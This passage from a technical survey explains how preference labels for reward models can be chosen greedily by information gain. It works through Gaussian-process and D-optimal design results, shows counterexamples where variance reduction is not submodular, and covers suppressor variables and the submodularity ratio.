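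The subtracted term, $H(Y_e \mid \theta)$, is the part of an answer's unpredictability that comes from the rater. If two responses are known to be equally good, the predicted probability is again one half, so entropy sampling ranks this comparison as high as the previous one. But its information gain is $0.69 - 0.69 = 0$, because the answer is pure noise.

Krause and Guestrin compared information gain with joint entropy on data from real sensors. For temperatures in a research laboratory, five sensors chosen by information gain gave better predictions than any set of up to 20 sensors chosen by joint entropy. On highway traffic data, sets chosen greedily for joint entropy had slightly less information gain than sets chosen at random.

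Computing an information gain is harder than proving that it shrinks as the set grows. The joint entropy of 500 comparisons is a sum over $2^{500}$ possible patterns of answers. Krause and Guestrin estimate each gain by drawing random answers for the comparisons already in the set, computing the entropy of the next answer for each draw, and averaging. For a two-way choice, their bound requires roughly 50,000 draws to get within 0.005 nats with 99 per cent confidence. In their sensor tests, raising the number of draws made little difference to the results, so the bound is probably very loose. But every draw requires a new posterior, which takes little computation for a Gaussian process and a lot for a neural network.

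They also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on $1 - 1/e$ for information gain in general, unless P = NP. Their proof reduces maximum coverage to a labelling problem in which the parameters are independent fair coin flips and each label reveals the values of some subset of them. The information gain of a set of labels, in bits, is then the number of distinct coin flips it reveals. Maximum coverage is therefore a special case of maximizing information gain, so Feige's hardness result for maximum coverage also applies to information gain.

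### Information about a single prediction

Whether the independence condition holds depends on what the labels are meant to reveal. Krause and Guestrin give an example with two fair coin flips, where the target is whether the coins differ. Neither coin alone carries any information about the target, but together they determine it, so the second coin's gain rises from 0 to 0.69 nats once the first is known. The condition fails because the coins, though independent of each other, are not independent given the target.

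Submodularity can also fail in this way for continuous Gaussian quantities. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (Bingham, 2026), a paper about choosing medical tests, gives an example in which the target is the sum of three independent parts, each with variance 1, and only the first two can be measured. Measuring the first part explains one third of the variance, which gives 0.20 nats of information. Measuring the second then explains half of the remaining variance and gives 0.35 nats, whereas it would have given only 0.20 if measured first.

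Bingham concludes that using the Gaussian-process result to justify greedy selection for one fixed target misapplies it. The guarantee does hold if the measurements are independent given that target. Labels easily meet this condition when the target is $\theta$ as a whole, because $\theta$ contains everything systematic that the answers have in common (unless raters share biases that the model leaves out). They may not meet it when the target is the reward of a single output, because two comparisons can both depend on some other response whose reward is unknown, and knowing the target's reward does not remove that dependence.

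### The Gaussian case

With Gaussian rewards and real-valued labels, the entropies have a closed form. A Gaussian vector with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has entropy $\tfrac12 \ln\det(2\pi e\,\Sigma)$. The labels in $S$ have covariance $K_S + N_S$ before anyone knows the rewards, and only the noise $N_S$ afterwards. Subtracting the two entropies gives

$$F(S) = \tfrac12 \ln\det\!\left(I + N_S^{-1}K_S\right), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tfrac12 \ln\det\!\left(I + K_S/\sigma^2\right)$$

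if every label has the same noise variance $\sigma^2$. The second expression is the one that Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, use.

The marginal gain is simpler still. Let $v_e(S)$ be the posterior variance of the noise-free value of label $e$ after the labels in $S$ arrive, and let $\sigma_e^2$ be its noise variance. Then

$$F(e \mid S) = \tfrac12 \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{v_e(S)}{\sigma_e^2}\right).$$

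*Stochastic Path Planning in Correlated Obstacle Fields* (2025) uses this formula to prove submodularity directly when each sensor has its own noise level. Adding observations never raises the posterior variance of a Gaussian quantity, and the logarithm increases with its argument, so the gain never rises either.

These formulas give the information gains in the earlier example with three responses, where A and B are low-noise comparisons of neighbouring responses and X is a noisy comparison of the first and third. All three reward differences have a prior variance of 2. Label A alone provides $\tfrac12\ln(1 + 2/0.1) = 1.52$ nats, while X alone provides $\tfrac12\ln(1 + 2/6) = 0.14$. The table gives the marginal gain of each label, in nats, as the set grows.

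| Label | Added to the empty set | Added to A | Added to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.52 | | |
| B | 1.52 | 1.39 | |
| X | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.015 |

Label B loses a little value once A is in the set because both involve the second response. Label X loses most of its value once A and B are both in the set, because the differences they measure add up to the one X measures. With a budget of two, the greedy algorithm picks A and B in either order and gains 2.92 nats. A and X would give 1.64, so the greedy set is optimal here, although the theorem guarantees only 75 per cent of the optimal value for this budget.

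The size of these numbers depends on labels that measure how much better one response is than another. A rater who only picks the better of two responses provides at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69, nats per comparison, so 500 such comparisons provide at most 347 nats in total.

### Last-layer reward models

For a reward model that learns only its last layer, the same objective has a form that many papers on preference data use. Let $z_e$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in comparison $e$. Give each of the $d$ weights an independent Gaussian prior with variance $\tau^2$, let every label have noise variance $\sigma^2$, and set $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. The labels enter through the matrix

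$$V_S = \lambda I + \sum_{e \in S} z_e z_e^\top ,$$

and the information gain is $\tfrac12 \ln\det V_S - \tfrac{d}{2}\ln\lambda$. The second term is a constant, so the developer only has to maximise $\ln\det V_S$. The guarantee still covers only the rise above the empty set's value, which is about $-18{,}900$ with 4,096 weights and $\lambda = 0.01$.

To find the marginal gain, write $u = V_S^{-1/2}z_e$, so that

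$$V_S + z_e z_e^\top = V_S^{1/2}\left(I + uu^\top\right)V_S^{1/2}.$$

The matrix in the middle stretches space by $1 + u^\top u$ in the direction of $u$ and leaves every perpendicular direction alone. Its determinant is therefore $1 + u^\top u = 1 + z_e^\top V_S^{-1} z_e$. This is the matrix determinant lemma, and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\det V_{S \cup \{e\}} - \ln\det V_S = \ln\!\left(1 + z_e^\top V_S^{-1} z_e\right).$$

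The information gain is half of this. The posterior covariance of the weights is $\sigma^2 V_S^{-1}$, so $z_e^\top V_S^{-1} z_e$ is the posterior variance of the reward difference divided by the noise variance, as in the Gaussian-process formula. Each new label makes $V_S$ larger and its inverse smaller, so the gain from any other label cannot increase.

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) derive the same gain for a more elaborate selection problem in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, to improve the model on several goals at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Each label is a rater's judgement of one pair on one goal. Each goal has its own matrix $V$, and the objective is the sum of the matrices' log determinants,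 which is submodular because each term is. They replace $z_e$ with the direction in which they expect the label to move the language model's parameters, compressed to 4,096 numbers.

Their proof holds for "fixed round features". The language model does not change while the algorithm picks a round's 300 labels, so every candidate keeps the same vector and the theorem applies. Training on those labels then changes the model, which changes the vectors of any candidates in the next round. Vectors from earlier rounds stay in the matrix at their old values, even though the updated model would give the same comparisons different vectors. So the guarantee covers the choice of labels within each round, given the matrix at its start, but not the whole sequence of rounds. It also does not cover the first round, in which Vu and colleagues choose labels at random.

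Vu and colleagues' objective is not information gain in the strict sense, either. The vector's length is proportional to the gap between the language model's own preference and an estimate of the rater's. If both are one half, the vector is zero and the label adds nothing to the objective, even though the rater's answer is maximally uncertain. The log determinant is submodular for any fixed vectors, so proving submodularity does not show that the vectors measure anything useful. Vu and colleagues say that their result gives no guarantee about how well the trained model generalises.

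The formula for the gain also makes the greedy algorithm cheap. After it selects a comparison with vector $a$, the score $z^\top V^{-1} z$ of every other candidate falls by

$$\frac{(z^\top V^{-1} a)^2}{1 + a^\top V^{-1} a},$$

which takes one inner product per candidate. The inverse itself needs only a correction of the same kind, the Sherman-Morrison update. For 20,000 candidates, 4,096 features and 500 labels, the whole run takes roughly 60 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds.

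### Choosing the most uncertain comparison

If all labels have the same noise variance, the gain $\tfrac12\ln(1 + v_e(S)/\sigma^2)$ is largest for the candidate with the highest posterior variance. A developer who always labels the candidate the model is most uncertain about is therefore running the greedy algorithm for information gain, as Srinivas and colleagues point out for Gaussian processes. The 63 per cent guarantee therefore applies to this method.

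The developer has to recompute the variances after every choice, but can do this before any labels arrive. Ranking the pool once and taking the top 500 does not have the 1 - 1/e guarantee. For comparisons, the relevant variance is that of the difference between the two rewards, because two very uncertain rewards can have a well-known difference if they are strongly positively correlated.

The rule also requires equal noise. In the example with three responses, all three differences have an initial variance of 2, so the rule ranks A and X equally, even though A provides more than ten times as much information. With unequal noise, the greedy choice is the candidate with the highest ratio of posterior variance to noise variance.

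Choosing the prediction with the highest variance differs from choosing the one whose label most reduces the total variance of all predictions. Suppose a pool has 60 comparisons, each with a noise variance of 0.1. Ten are oddities, perhaps garbled responses, whose reward differences have variance 1.1 and are uncorrelated with everything else. The other 50 have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with one another. With a budget of ten, the highest-variance rule labels all ten oddities, because no other label reduces their variance. This set maximizes information gain for that budget, at 12.4 nats.

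But it lowers the total variance over the pool only from 61 to 50.9. Swapping one oddity for one of the 50 similar comparisons would reduce the information gain by 0.04 nats but lower the total variance to 14.9, because that one label also gives the developer a lot of information about the other 49. Most developers would prefer the second set. However, total variance reduction is not submodular in general, so the proofs above do not extend to it.

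Srinivas and colleagues also object that the rule reduces uncertainty everywhere, which is wasteful if the aim is to find the best options. A reward model used to train a language model mostly needs to be accurate on good responses, but information gain about all the parameters gives those responses no special weight.

### D-optimal design

Statisticians have another way to maximise the same determinant. Instead of a set of labels, they choose a share $\pi_e$ of the budget for each comparison. The D-optimal design (D for determinant) is the list of shares that maximises

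$$\ln\det V_\pi, \qquad \text{where } V_\pi = \sum_e \pi_e z_e z_e^\top .$$

Because the shares can be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1, the problem is concave, and a standard solver can find its global optimum. The developer then rounds the shares to whole numbers of labels. With a budget of 500 labels, a comparison with a 2 per cent share goes to ten raters.

This design is attractive because the D-optimal shares also minimise the largest value of $z_e^\top V_\pi^{-1} z_e$ over the pool, a criterion known as G-optimality. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved this in 1960 and showed that the minimum is $d$, the number of features. For any shares, the average of $z_e^\top V_\pi^{-1} z_e$ weighted by $\pi$ is the trace of $V_\pi^{-1}V_\pi$, which is $d$, so the largest value is at least $d$. Each $z_e^\top V_\pi^{-1} z_e$ is also the derivative of $\ln\det V_\pi$ with respect to $\pi_e$. If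 some comparison's derivative exceeded the weighted average, moving budget towards it would raise the determinant. At the optimum none does, so the largest value is exactly $d$.

With $n$ labels divided in these proportions, the variance of every reward difference in the pool is at most $d/n$ times the noise variance. Greedy selection has no comparable guarantee for individual predictions.

In the example with three responses, the optimal design gives half the budget to A, half to B and nothing to X. With two labels, the greedy algorithm also picks A and B. With three, the methods differ if the greedy algorithm can label each response only once, because it must then pick X, which adds 0.015 nats, while a second rater's label on A would add 0.33.

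*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to apply this theory to human preference data. It extends the theorem from single comparisons to ranked lists of responses, so each question to a rater contributes several feature differences at once. The paper illustrates the benefit of design with a pool in which only one of $L$ questions carries information about a certain feature. Uniform sampling reaches that question once in every $L$ labels on average, so its error bound grows with the size of the pool. The optimal design gives the question a fixed share of the labels, and the squared prediction error falls in proportion to $d^2/n$, up to logarithmic factors, however large the pool is.

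They tested the method on 2,000 questions, each with two answers, from a dataset published by Anthropic. It needed 300 labels to rank answers as well as uniform sampling and other baselines did with 1,000. However, they simulated the raters with the same kind of linear model that the theory assumes and compressed each question-answer pair to 36 features, so this is a favourable test.

In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) work directly with Bradley-Terry comparisons. They measure error on the worst prompt, as the amount of true reward a developer loses by taking the learned model's favourite response instead of the best one. Their bound on this loss matches a lower bound for any method, up to constants and logarithms. They compute the design with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly shifts some of the budget to the comparison with the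 largest $z_e^\top V^{-1} z_e$. The greedy algorithm uses the same criterion, but Frank-Wolfe can also take budget back from earlier choices.

Both papers replace the unknown factor $p(1-p)$ in a comparison's information with a constant. They assume that feature vectors and weights have length at most 1, so every reward difference lies between $-2$ and 2, and the factor lies between 0.105 and 0.25. The approximation can therefore misjudge the information in any direction by at most a factor of 2.4. Real reward models can produce much larger differences, which make the approximation worse. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a design that adapts to the answers, and found no benefit for pairs.

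Whether the design's guarantee is stronger than the greedy one depends mainly on the number of features. An optimal design needs at most $d(d+1)/2$ different comparisons, so rounding every share up adds no more than that many labels. For 36 features this is 666. A developer with 2,000 labels can compute the shares for 1,334 and keep the rest for rounding, which guarantees a worst variance of 0.027 times the noise variance. If the design includes the prior term $\lambda I$, as Scheid and colleagues' does, its information gain is at most

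$$\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{n}{n - d(d+1)/2}$$

below the best possible. That comes to 7.3 nats for 2,000 labels and 0.6 for 20,000. If the best score is 70 nats, the greedy theorem allows a shortfall of almost 26 at either budget.

A seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model has $d = 4{,}096$ features, so $d(d+1)/2$ is about 8.4 million, far beyond any budget for human labels. Five hundred labels can't cover 4,096 directions, so without a prior the variance of some predictions would be unbounded. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) cites a construction that uses only $d$ different comparisons, but that is still 4,096, and the result can be worse than the G-optimal design by a factor of order $\sqrt{d}$. The greedy guarantee holds for any budget and any number of features.

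The design also relies on sending the same comparison to several raters. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, allow at most one label per prompt, which they consider more practical. To prove that their errors shrink in proportion to $d/\sqrt{n}$, they must also assume that the prompts and responses are diverse enough.

The fractional problem is also useful to a developer who runs the greedy algorithm. If no share may exceed one label, the problem's optimum is an upper bound on the score of every set that uses the same number of labels, which gives another guarantee for the developer's pool.

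## Counterexamples: variance reduction is not submodular even for a Gaussian process

A developer who cares about particular predictions, such as reward differences between answers the language model is likely to give, can choose the labels that most reduce the posterior variance of those predictions. The 1 - 1/e guarantee does not cover this objective in general, and greedy selection can do very badly on it.

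### Measuring error at chosen predictions

For a single target prediction $t$, variance reduction is the term subtracted in the formula for posterior variance:

$$F_t(S) = c_S^\top (K_S + N_S)^{-1} c_S .$$

For several targets, the objective is the sum of these terms. The posterior variance is the expected squared error of the prediction, so this objective measures accuracy directly. *An Improved Greedy Algorithm for Subset Selection in Linear Estimation* (Dutta, Wilde and Smith, 2022) uses it to choose where to sample soil in a large field when the farmer needs estimates at a fixed list of locations. Dutta, Wilde and Smith know of no direct relation between mutual information and the resulting estimation error.

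In *Transductive Active Learning*, Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024) study the general problem, in which the targets and the points available for labelling can be different sets. They compare two greedy rules, one that most reduces the entropy of the targets and one that most reduces their total variance. In simulations with Gaussian processes, both rules reduced uncertainty about the targets faster than labelling the most uncertain point did, and their advantage grew as the targets took up a smaller part of the domain. Some variance may remain however many labels the developer buys, for instance if the targets are outputs of a future model and can't be labelled yet. They prove that both rules reduce the variance to this minimum, but the proof assumes that the objective is submodular.

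Variance reduction is zero on the empty set and monotone, so submodularity is the only condition in doubt. The marginal gain of a label $e$ is

$$F_t(e \mid S) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(t, e \mid S)^2}{v_e(S) + \sigma_e^2},$$

where $v_e(S)$ is again the posterior variance of the label's noise-free value, and the numerator contains that value's posterior covariance with the target. For information gain about all parameters, the marginal gain rises and falls with $v_e(S)$, which can only shrink as $S$ grows. Here $v_e(S)$ is in the denominator, so when it shrinks it pushes the gain up. The covariance can move either way, and can even change sign.

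### A counterexample with points on a line

Dutta, Wilde and Smith give a counterexample with a single target at position 0 on a line. The prior variance and the noise variance are both 1, and the covariance between two points at distance $d$ is the widely used squared exponential, $e^{-d^2/2}$. If there is already a label at 0.6784, adding one at 0.6892 reduces the variance at the target by 0.1021. If there are already labels at both 0.6784 and 1.4869, adding the one at 0.6892 reduces it by 0.1025. The same label reduces the variance more when added to the larger set, so the objective is not submodular.

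The violation is small, about 0.4 per cent of the gain. It is larger relative to the gain from the distant label at 1.4869, which reduces the variance by only about 0.0011 after one of the nearby labels but by 0.0016 after both. With one nearby label, the model gives the distant label a small positive weight (0.026) in predicting the value at 0, because the distant label is weak evidence about the general level of the function. With two, the level near 0.68 is better determined, and the model uses the distant label to estimate a slope. A high value at 1.4869 then suggests that the function rises to the right and is lower at 0, so the weight becomes negative ($-0.031$). The gain depends on the square of the covariance, so it falls to zero and rises again as the covariance changes sign.

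A developer could reasonably ignore an effect of this size. But nothing in the definition of a Gaussian process keeps such effects small.

### A large failure with three responses

The failure is much larger in the earlier example with three responses, where labels A and B measure $r_1 - r_2$ and $r_2 - r_3$ with noise variance 0.1, and label X measures $r_1 - r_3$ with noise variance 6. The target is $t = r_1 - r_3$, with prior variance 2.

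Label A has a covariance of 1 with the target and a variance of 2.1 including noise, so alone it removes $1/2.1 = 0.476$. The same is true of B. The covariance between the two labels is $-1$, because $r_2$ enters them with opposite signs. Together they remove

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2.1 & -1\\ -1 & 2.1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 1\end{pmatrix} = \frac{6.2}{3.41} = 1.818 .$$

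So B removes 0.476 alone but 1.342 after A, which is 2.8 times as much.

Label X has a covariance of 2 with the target and a variance of 8, so alone it removes $4/8 = 0.5$. With a budget of two, the greedy algorithm therefore takes X first. A and B are then tied, and adding either one, say A, brings the total to

$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}8 & 1\\ 1 & 2.1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}2\\ 1\end{pmatrix} = \frac{12.4}{15.8} = 0.785 .$$

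The greedy pair removes 43 per cent of the 1.818 that A and B would remove. If variance reduction were submodular, the theorem would guarantee at least 75 per cent for this budget. Even a pair drawn at random would remove more, 1.13 on average. Greedy selection for information gain about all the rewards picks A and B, so on this pool it reduces the target's variance more than greedy selection aimed at the target does.

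The upper bound for a specific pool fails too. The two largest gains at the empty set are 0.5 and 0.476, so by this bound no pair could remove more than 0.976. A developer who relied on it would conclude that the greedy pair had at least 80 per cent of the best score.

With a budget of three, the algorithm would then pick B, and its successive gains would be 0.5, 0.285 and 1.04. Greedy gains never rise from one step to the next when the objective is submodular, so the rise to 1.04 proves that this objective is not. If a run stops before such a rise, its gains can't be used to detect the violation.

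No fixed percentage guarantee holds for variance reduction in every Gaussian model. Suppose the second response is so unusual that its reward has a prior variance of 100 instead of 1. A alone then removes only $1/101.1$, about 0.01, because it mostly reflects the unknown $r_2$. But A and B together still remove 1.818, since $r_2$ cancels when the developer adds the two labels. If X is so noisy that it removes only 0.02, the greedy algorithm still takes it first and finishes with 0.03, less than 2 per cent of the best pair's score. A larger prior variance for $r_2$ and a noisier X bring the greedy algorithm's share as close to zero as one likes.

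### Why taking logarithms does not help

Replacing the variance with its logarithm turns the objective into the information gain about $t$ alone, $\tfrac12 \ln\left(\operatorname{Var}(t)/\operatorname{Var}(t \mid S)\right)$, which is still not submodular. The violation is much larger here than in Bingham's example.

| Labels | Variance removed from $r_1 - r_3$ | Information about $r_1 - r_3$, in nats |
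|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 0.476 | 0.14 |
| X alone | 0.500 | 0.14 |
| X and A | 0.785 | 0.25 |
| A and B | 1.818 | 1.20 |

X provides slightly more information than A before rounding, so the greedy algorithm again makes the same choices. The pair it chooses provides 21 per cent of the best pair's information, an even lower share than for variance.

The cause is again that the labels are not independent given the target. Before any labelling, label B has a variance of 2.1, or 1.6 given $t$. After label A, these variances fall to 1.62 and 0.19. The second falls so far because subtracting A's precise measurement of $r_1 - r_2$ from $t = r_1 - r_3$ gives $r_2 - r_3$ almost exactly.

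When the labels are independent given the target, variance reduction is submodular as well as information gain. Each label then adds a fixed amount $w_e$ to the precision, the inverse of the variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(t \mid S) = \frac{1}{1/\operatorname{Var}(t) + \sum_{e \in S} w_e}.$$

The variance removed and the information gained both grow more slowly as this sum increases, so a label's gain shrinks as other labels are added. For example, if several raters each supply their own version of label X, the first removes 0.5 from the target's variance and the second removes 0.3.

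The remaining noise is also independent if the targets include every point that can be labelled, and Hübotter and colleagues prove that this makes information gain submodular for a Gaussian process. Variance reduction can still fail to be submodular under this condition. With all three reward differences as targets, the total prior variance is 6, and the reduction in it is submodular on this pool, with B removing 2.86 alone and 2.77 after A. But if the pool contains a second copy of comparison X and the total counts it as a further target, B removes 3.33 alone and 4.12 after A, so submodularity fails.

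*Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) notes that, in machine learning more broadly, measures of information about predictions are usually not submodular either. Waiting for each answer before choosing the next label does not avoid the problem. Bingham shows that complementary measurements also violate adaptive submodularity, the version of submodularity that would extend the guarantee to sequential choices.

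### Suppressor variables

Labels A and B are complementary, meaning that they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. The same effect occurs in regression. *Synergy, suppression and immorality* (Whittaker, Martin and Xiang, 2015) traces it to Horst, who in 1941 described a variable that predicts little or nothing by itself but improves a prediction when added to another variable. It is called a "suppressor variable" because it removes, or suppresses, irrelevant variation in the other variable. In the three-response example, the irrelevant variation is the reward of the second response, which affects A but not the target.

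Whittaker and colleagues distinguish three forms of suppression, and small changes to the labelling problem produce all of them:

- **Reciprocal suppression** occurs when two variables each predict the target but are negatively correlated with each other, as A and B are.
- **Classical suppression** occurs when a variable has no correlation with the target at all. With four responses and the target $r_1 - r_4$, a comparison of $r_2$ with $r_3$ is worth nothing alone. If raters have already compared $r_1$ with $r_2$ and $r_3$ with $r_4$, it removes 0.79 from a variance of 2 (again with noise variance 0.1).
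- **Negative suppression** occurs when all the correlations are positive but one variable has a negative weight in the joint prediction. The distant label in Dutta, Wilde and Smith's example has this effect.

*Submodularity in Statistics* (Johnson, Stine and Foster, 2015) reproduces a small dataset from Miller on which greedy selection fails badly. The target is exactly the difference between two features. Both features have values near 1,000 or $-1{,}000$, but their difference is never larger than 2. Their correlations with the target are 0 and $-0.0016$. A third feature has a correlation of 0.45, so the greedy algorithm picks it first and explains 20 per cent of the variance. After that, neither of the other two appears to add anything, although together they would explain all of the variance.

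Whittaker and colleagues prove that three Gaussian variables are complementary whenever exactly one of their three pairwise correlations is negative. A and B are both positively correlated with $r_1 - r_3$ and negatively correlated with each other, so submodularity fails. Reversing a comparison, for instance to $r_3 - r_2$, changes two signs and still leaves exactly one negative. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because suppression can also occur when all three correlations are positive.

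Whittaker and colleagues note that such synergies tend to be rare. In measurements of 374 pig carcasses, they found synergies in two of the nine groups of three variables they examined. Synergies are probably more common in comparison data. If rewards are independent with equal prior variances, then for any responses A, B and C, comparing A with C and C with B reduces the variance of the reward difference between A and B by more than the sum of the reductions from each comparison alone.

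### The suppressor-free condition

Das and Kempe turned the absence of suppressors into a condition for greedy selection in *Algorithms for subset selection in linear regression* (2008). They proved a constant-factor guarantee for problems with no "conditional suppressor variables". To state the condition, write $y_i^{S}$ for the part of label $i$ that the labels in $S$ cannot predict. For every set $S$ and every two further labels $i$ and $j$, the condition is

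$$\left|\operatorname{Corr}\!\left(t,\, y_i^{S \cup \{j\}}\right)\right| \le \left|\operatorname{Corr}\!\left(t,\, y_i^{S}\right)\right| .$$

This condition requires that accounting for one more label never makes the remaining part of another label a better predictor of the target. The three-response example violates it, because B has a correlation of 0.49 with the target, but the part of B that remains after accounting for A has a correlation of 0.82.

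The marginal gain of label $i$ equals $\operatorname{Var}(t)$ times the square of the correlation on the right, so squaring both sides gives the pairwise test that Bach proves equivalent to submodularity. Johnson and colleagues also point out that variance reduction is submodular exactly when there are no suppressors. For several targets, the total variance reduction is submodular if each target meets the condition, because a sum of submodular functions is submodular. The total can also be submodular when not every target meets it, as with the three reward differences.

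The condition restates submodularity, so it doesn't make submodularity easier to verify on a large pool, which has too many possible sets $S$ to check each one. It is useful when someone can prove it for a whole class of models.

### Graph-based models that meet the condition

Ma, Garnett and Schneider (2012) found such a class in *Submodularity in Batch Active Learning and Survey Problems on Gaussian Random Fields*. In their model, each item is a node in a graph, and edges with non-negative weights $w_{ij}$ connect similar items. The prior gives lower probability to values that differ between strongly connected items, through a penalty proportional to $\sum w_{ij}(y_i - y_j)^2$. The inverse of the prior covariance matrix is then the graph Laplacian $L$, whose off-diagonal entries are zero or negative and whose rows each sum to zero or more. Ma and colleagues prove that if the graph is connected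 and $L$ is invertible, the variance reduction summed over any set of targets is submodular, so the $1 - 1/e$ guarantee holds.

The proof begins with the observation that covariances in this model are sums over paths in the graph. Let $D$ be the diagonal of $L$ and $W$ the matrix of edge weights, so that $L = D - W$. Then

$$L^{-1} = \left(I + D^{-1}W + (D^{-1}W)^2 + \cdots\right) D^{-1}.$$

Every term is non-negative, and the $m$-th power sums over the paths with $m$ steps. Labelling an item removes its node and every path through it, so covariances can shrink towards zero but not become negative. The marginal gain at a target is the variance of the new label times the square of that label's weight in the prediction. Ma and colleagues show that neither factor can increase as the set of labels grows.

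These labels are exact, but the same model can also represent noisy labels. The developer adds a node for each label, connects it only to the item the label measures, and treats the label as an exact reading of that node.

Points on a line with covariance $e^{-d}$ form a model of this kind, because each point depends directly only on its two neighbours. If this covariance replaces the squared exponential in Dutta, Wilde and Smith's example, adding the distant label to the set reduces the gain of the label at 0.6892 from 0.042 to 0.038. With this rougher covariance, a distant point carries no information about slope, so its weight never becomes negative.

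The result is of limited use for reward models because it covers predictions of the values at the nodes, here the rewards themselves, while preference data concerns differences between rewards. Suppose two similar responses have rewards with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and a rater can give each one a numerical score with noise variance 0.1. Scoring the first response removes 0.23 from the variance of the difference between their rewards, and scoring the second then removes 0.61. Each score is hard to interpret alone because both contain the part of the reward that the two responses share. The second reduction is larger than the first even though the rewards satisfy the conditions of Ma and colleagues' theorem.

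### A result cited without its condition

Some papers cite Das and Kempe's result as if it held for every Gaussian process. *A QUBO Model for Gaussian Process Variance Reduction* (Bottarelli and Farinelli, 2019) translates the problem of choosing measurement locations into a form that a quantum annealer accepts. In the introduction, Bottarelli and Farinelli correctly write that Das and Kempe proved variance reduction submodular "in many cases", but in the background section they omit the qualification and write that variance reduction at any particular point has diminishing returns.

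The omission affects Bottarelli and Farinelli's proof that every interaction term in their model is positive. The proof assumes that two locations together always reduce the total variance over the whole domain by less than the sum of their separate reductions. This assumption may well hold for the smooth covariances and dense grids common in spatial work, but it does not hold for Gaussian processes in general. Dutta, Wilde and Smith's example does not refute it directly, because that example concerns a single target. The pool with two copies of comparison X is a counterexample, since A and B together reduce the total variance by 7.45, while their separate reductions sum to only 6.67.

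Bottarelli and Farinelli use the theorem to calculate how large a penalty they need to make the annealer select exactly the required number of locations. If an interaction term were negative, the calculated penalty could be too small. They mention that one can instead set the penalty to a very large number, which would avoid the problem. A developer who cites the same theorem to claim that greedy selection achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible variance reduction has no similar fix. The developer would need to prove that the pool contains no suppressors or accept a weaker guarantee, such as one based on the submodularity ratio.

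## Weaker guarantees for objectives that are nearly submodular

Variance reduction is not submodular in general, but the greedy guarantee weakens gradually as an objective departs from submodularity. *Submodular meets Spectral* (Das and Kempe, 2011) introduced the submodularity ratio to measure this departure and proved a guarantee that depends on it. The ratio is hard to determine for a real pool.

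### One changed line in the proof

Take a set $L$ of labels already chosen and a set $S$ of further labels. Add up the gains that the labels in $S$ would each have if they joined $L$ alone, and divide by the gain when they all join together. The submodularity ratio is the smallest value this fraction can take:

$$\gamma = \min_{L \cap S = \emptyset} \frac{\sum_{e \in S} F(e \mid L)}{F(L \cup S) - F(L)} .$$

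If the objective is submodular, the gain from adding the labels in $S$ together is at most the sum of their separate gains, so $\gamma$ is at least 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the gain from adding some group of labels together is twice the sum of their separate gains. If $\gamma$ is 0, some group of labels is useful together but each label is useless alone, as with the two coin flips when the target is whether they differ.

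The original proof used submodularity in only one line, where it bounded the joint gain of the best set's missing labels by the sum of their separate gains. By the definition of $\gamma$, that line becomes

$$F(S_{i-1} \cup S^*) - F(S_{i-1}) \le \frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{j=1}^{r} F(e_j \mid S_{i-1}).$$

The rest of the argument is unchanged. Each greedy step now closes at least $\gamma/k$ of the remaining gap instead of $1/k$, so

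$$F(S_k) \ge \left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{\gamma}{k}\right)^k\right]F(S^*) \ge \left(1 - e^{-\gamma}\right)F(S^*).$$

The guarantee is 55 per cent at $\gamma = 0.8$, 39 per cent at 0.5 and 18 per cent at 0.2. A developer who buys $k/\gamma$ labels instead of $k$ is again guaranteed 63 per cent of the best score for $k$ labels. *Approximate Submodularity and its Applications* (Das and Kempe, 2018) states the result for general set functions. The proof requires a monotone objective, and it uses the ratio only for sets $L$ that the greedy algorithm builds and sets $S$ of at most $k$ labels.

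Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017), in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*, improve the guarantee to $(1 - e^{-\alpha\gamma})/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a version of curvature that also applies to objectives that aren't submodular. They construct an objective for every $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ on which greedy selection does no better than the finite-budget form of this bound, so nobody can prove a better guarantee from $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ alone.

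### The ratio for three responses

In the example with three responses and the target $r_1 - r_3$, the minimum occurs when $L$ contains the noisy label X and $S$ contains A and B. Once X is in the set, labels A and B would each remove 0.285 from the target's variance, or 0.570 in total, but together they remove 1.324. So $\gamma = 0.570/1.324 = 0.43$, and greedy selection is guaranteed 35 per cent of the best score. The greedy pair reached 43 per cent (the match with $\gamma$ is a coincidence). Curvature doesn't help here, because X's gain falls by 99 per cent once A and B are in the set.

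The bound can be made almost exact on this pool. For a budget of two, the finite form gives 38 per cent. The proof also allows a different ratio at each step, and before any label is chosen the smallest ratio for a pair is 0.524. Using 0.524 for the first step and 0.430 for the second gives

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{0.524}{2}\right)\left(1 - \tfrac{0.430}{2}\right) = 0.42 .$$

When the second response has a prior variance of 100 and X removes only 0.02, $\gamma$ falls to about 0.011. The guarantee is then 1.1 per cent, and greedy selection reaches 1.6 per cent.

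A developer can check every pair of disjoint sets by hand when there are three labels, but a pool of 20,000 labels has $3^{20{,}000}$ such pairs. For a pool that large, the developer has to rely on a lower bound for $\gamma$ that is easier to compute.

### Eigenvalues and near-copies

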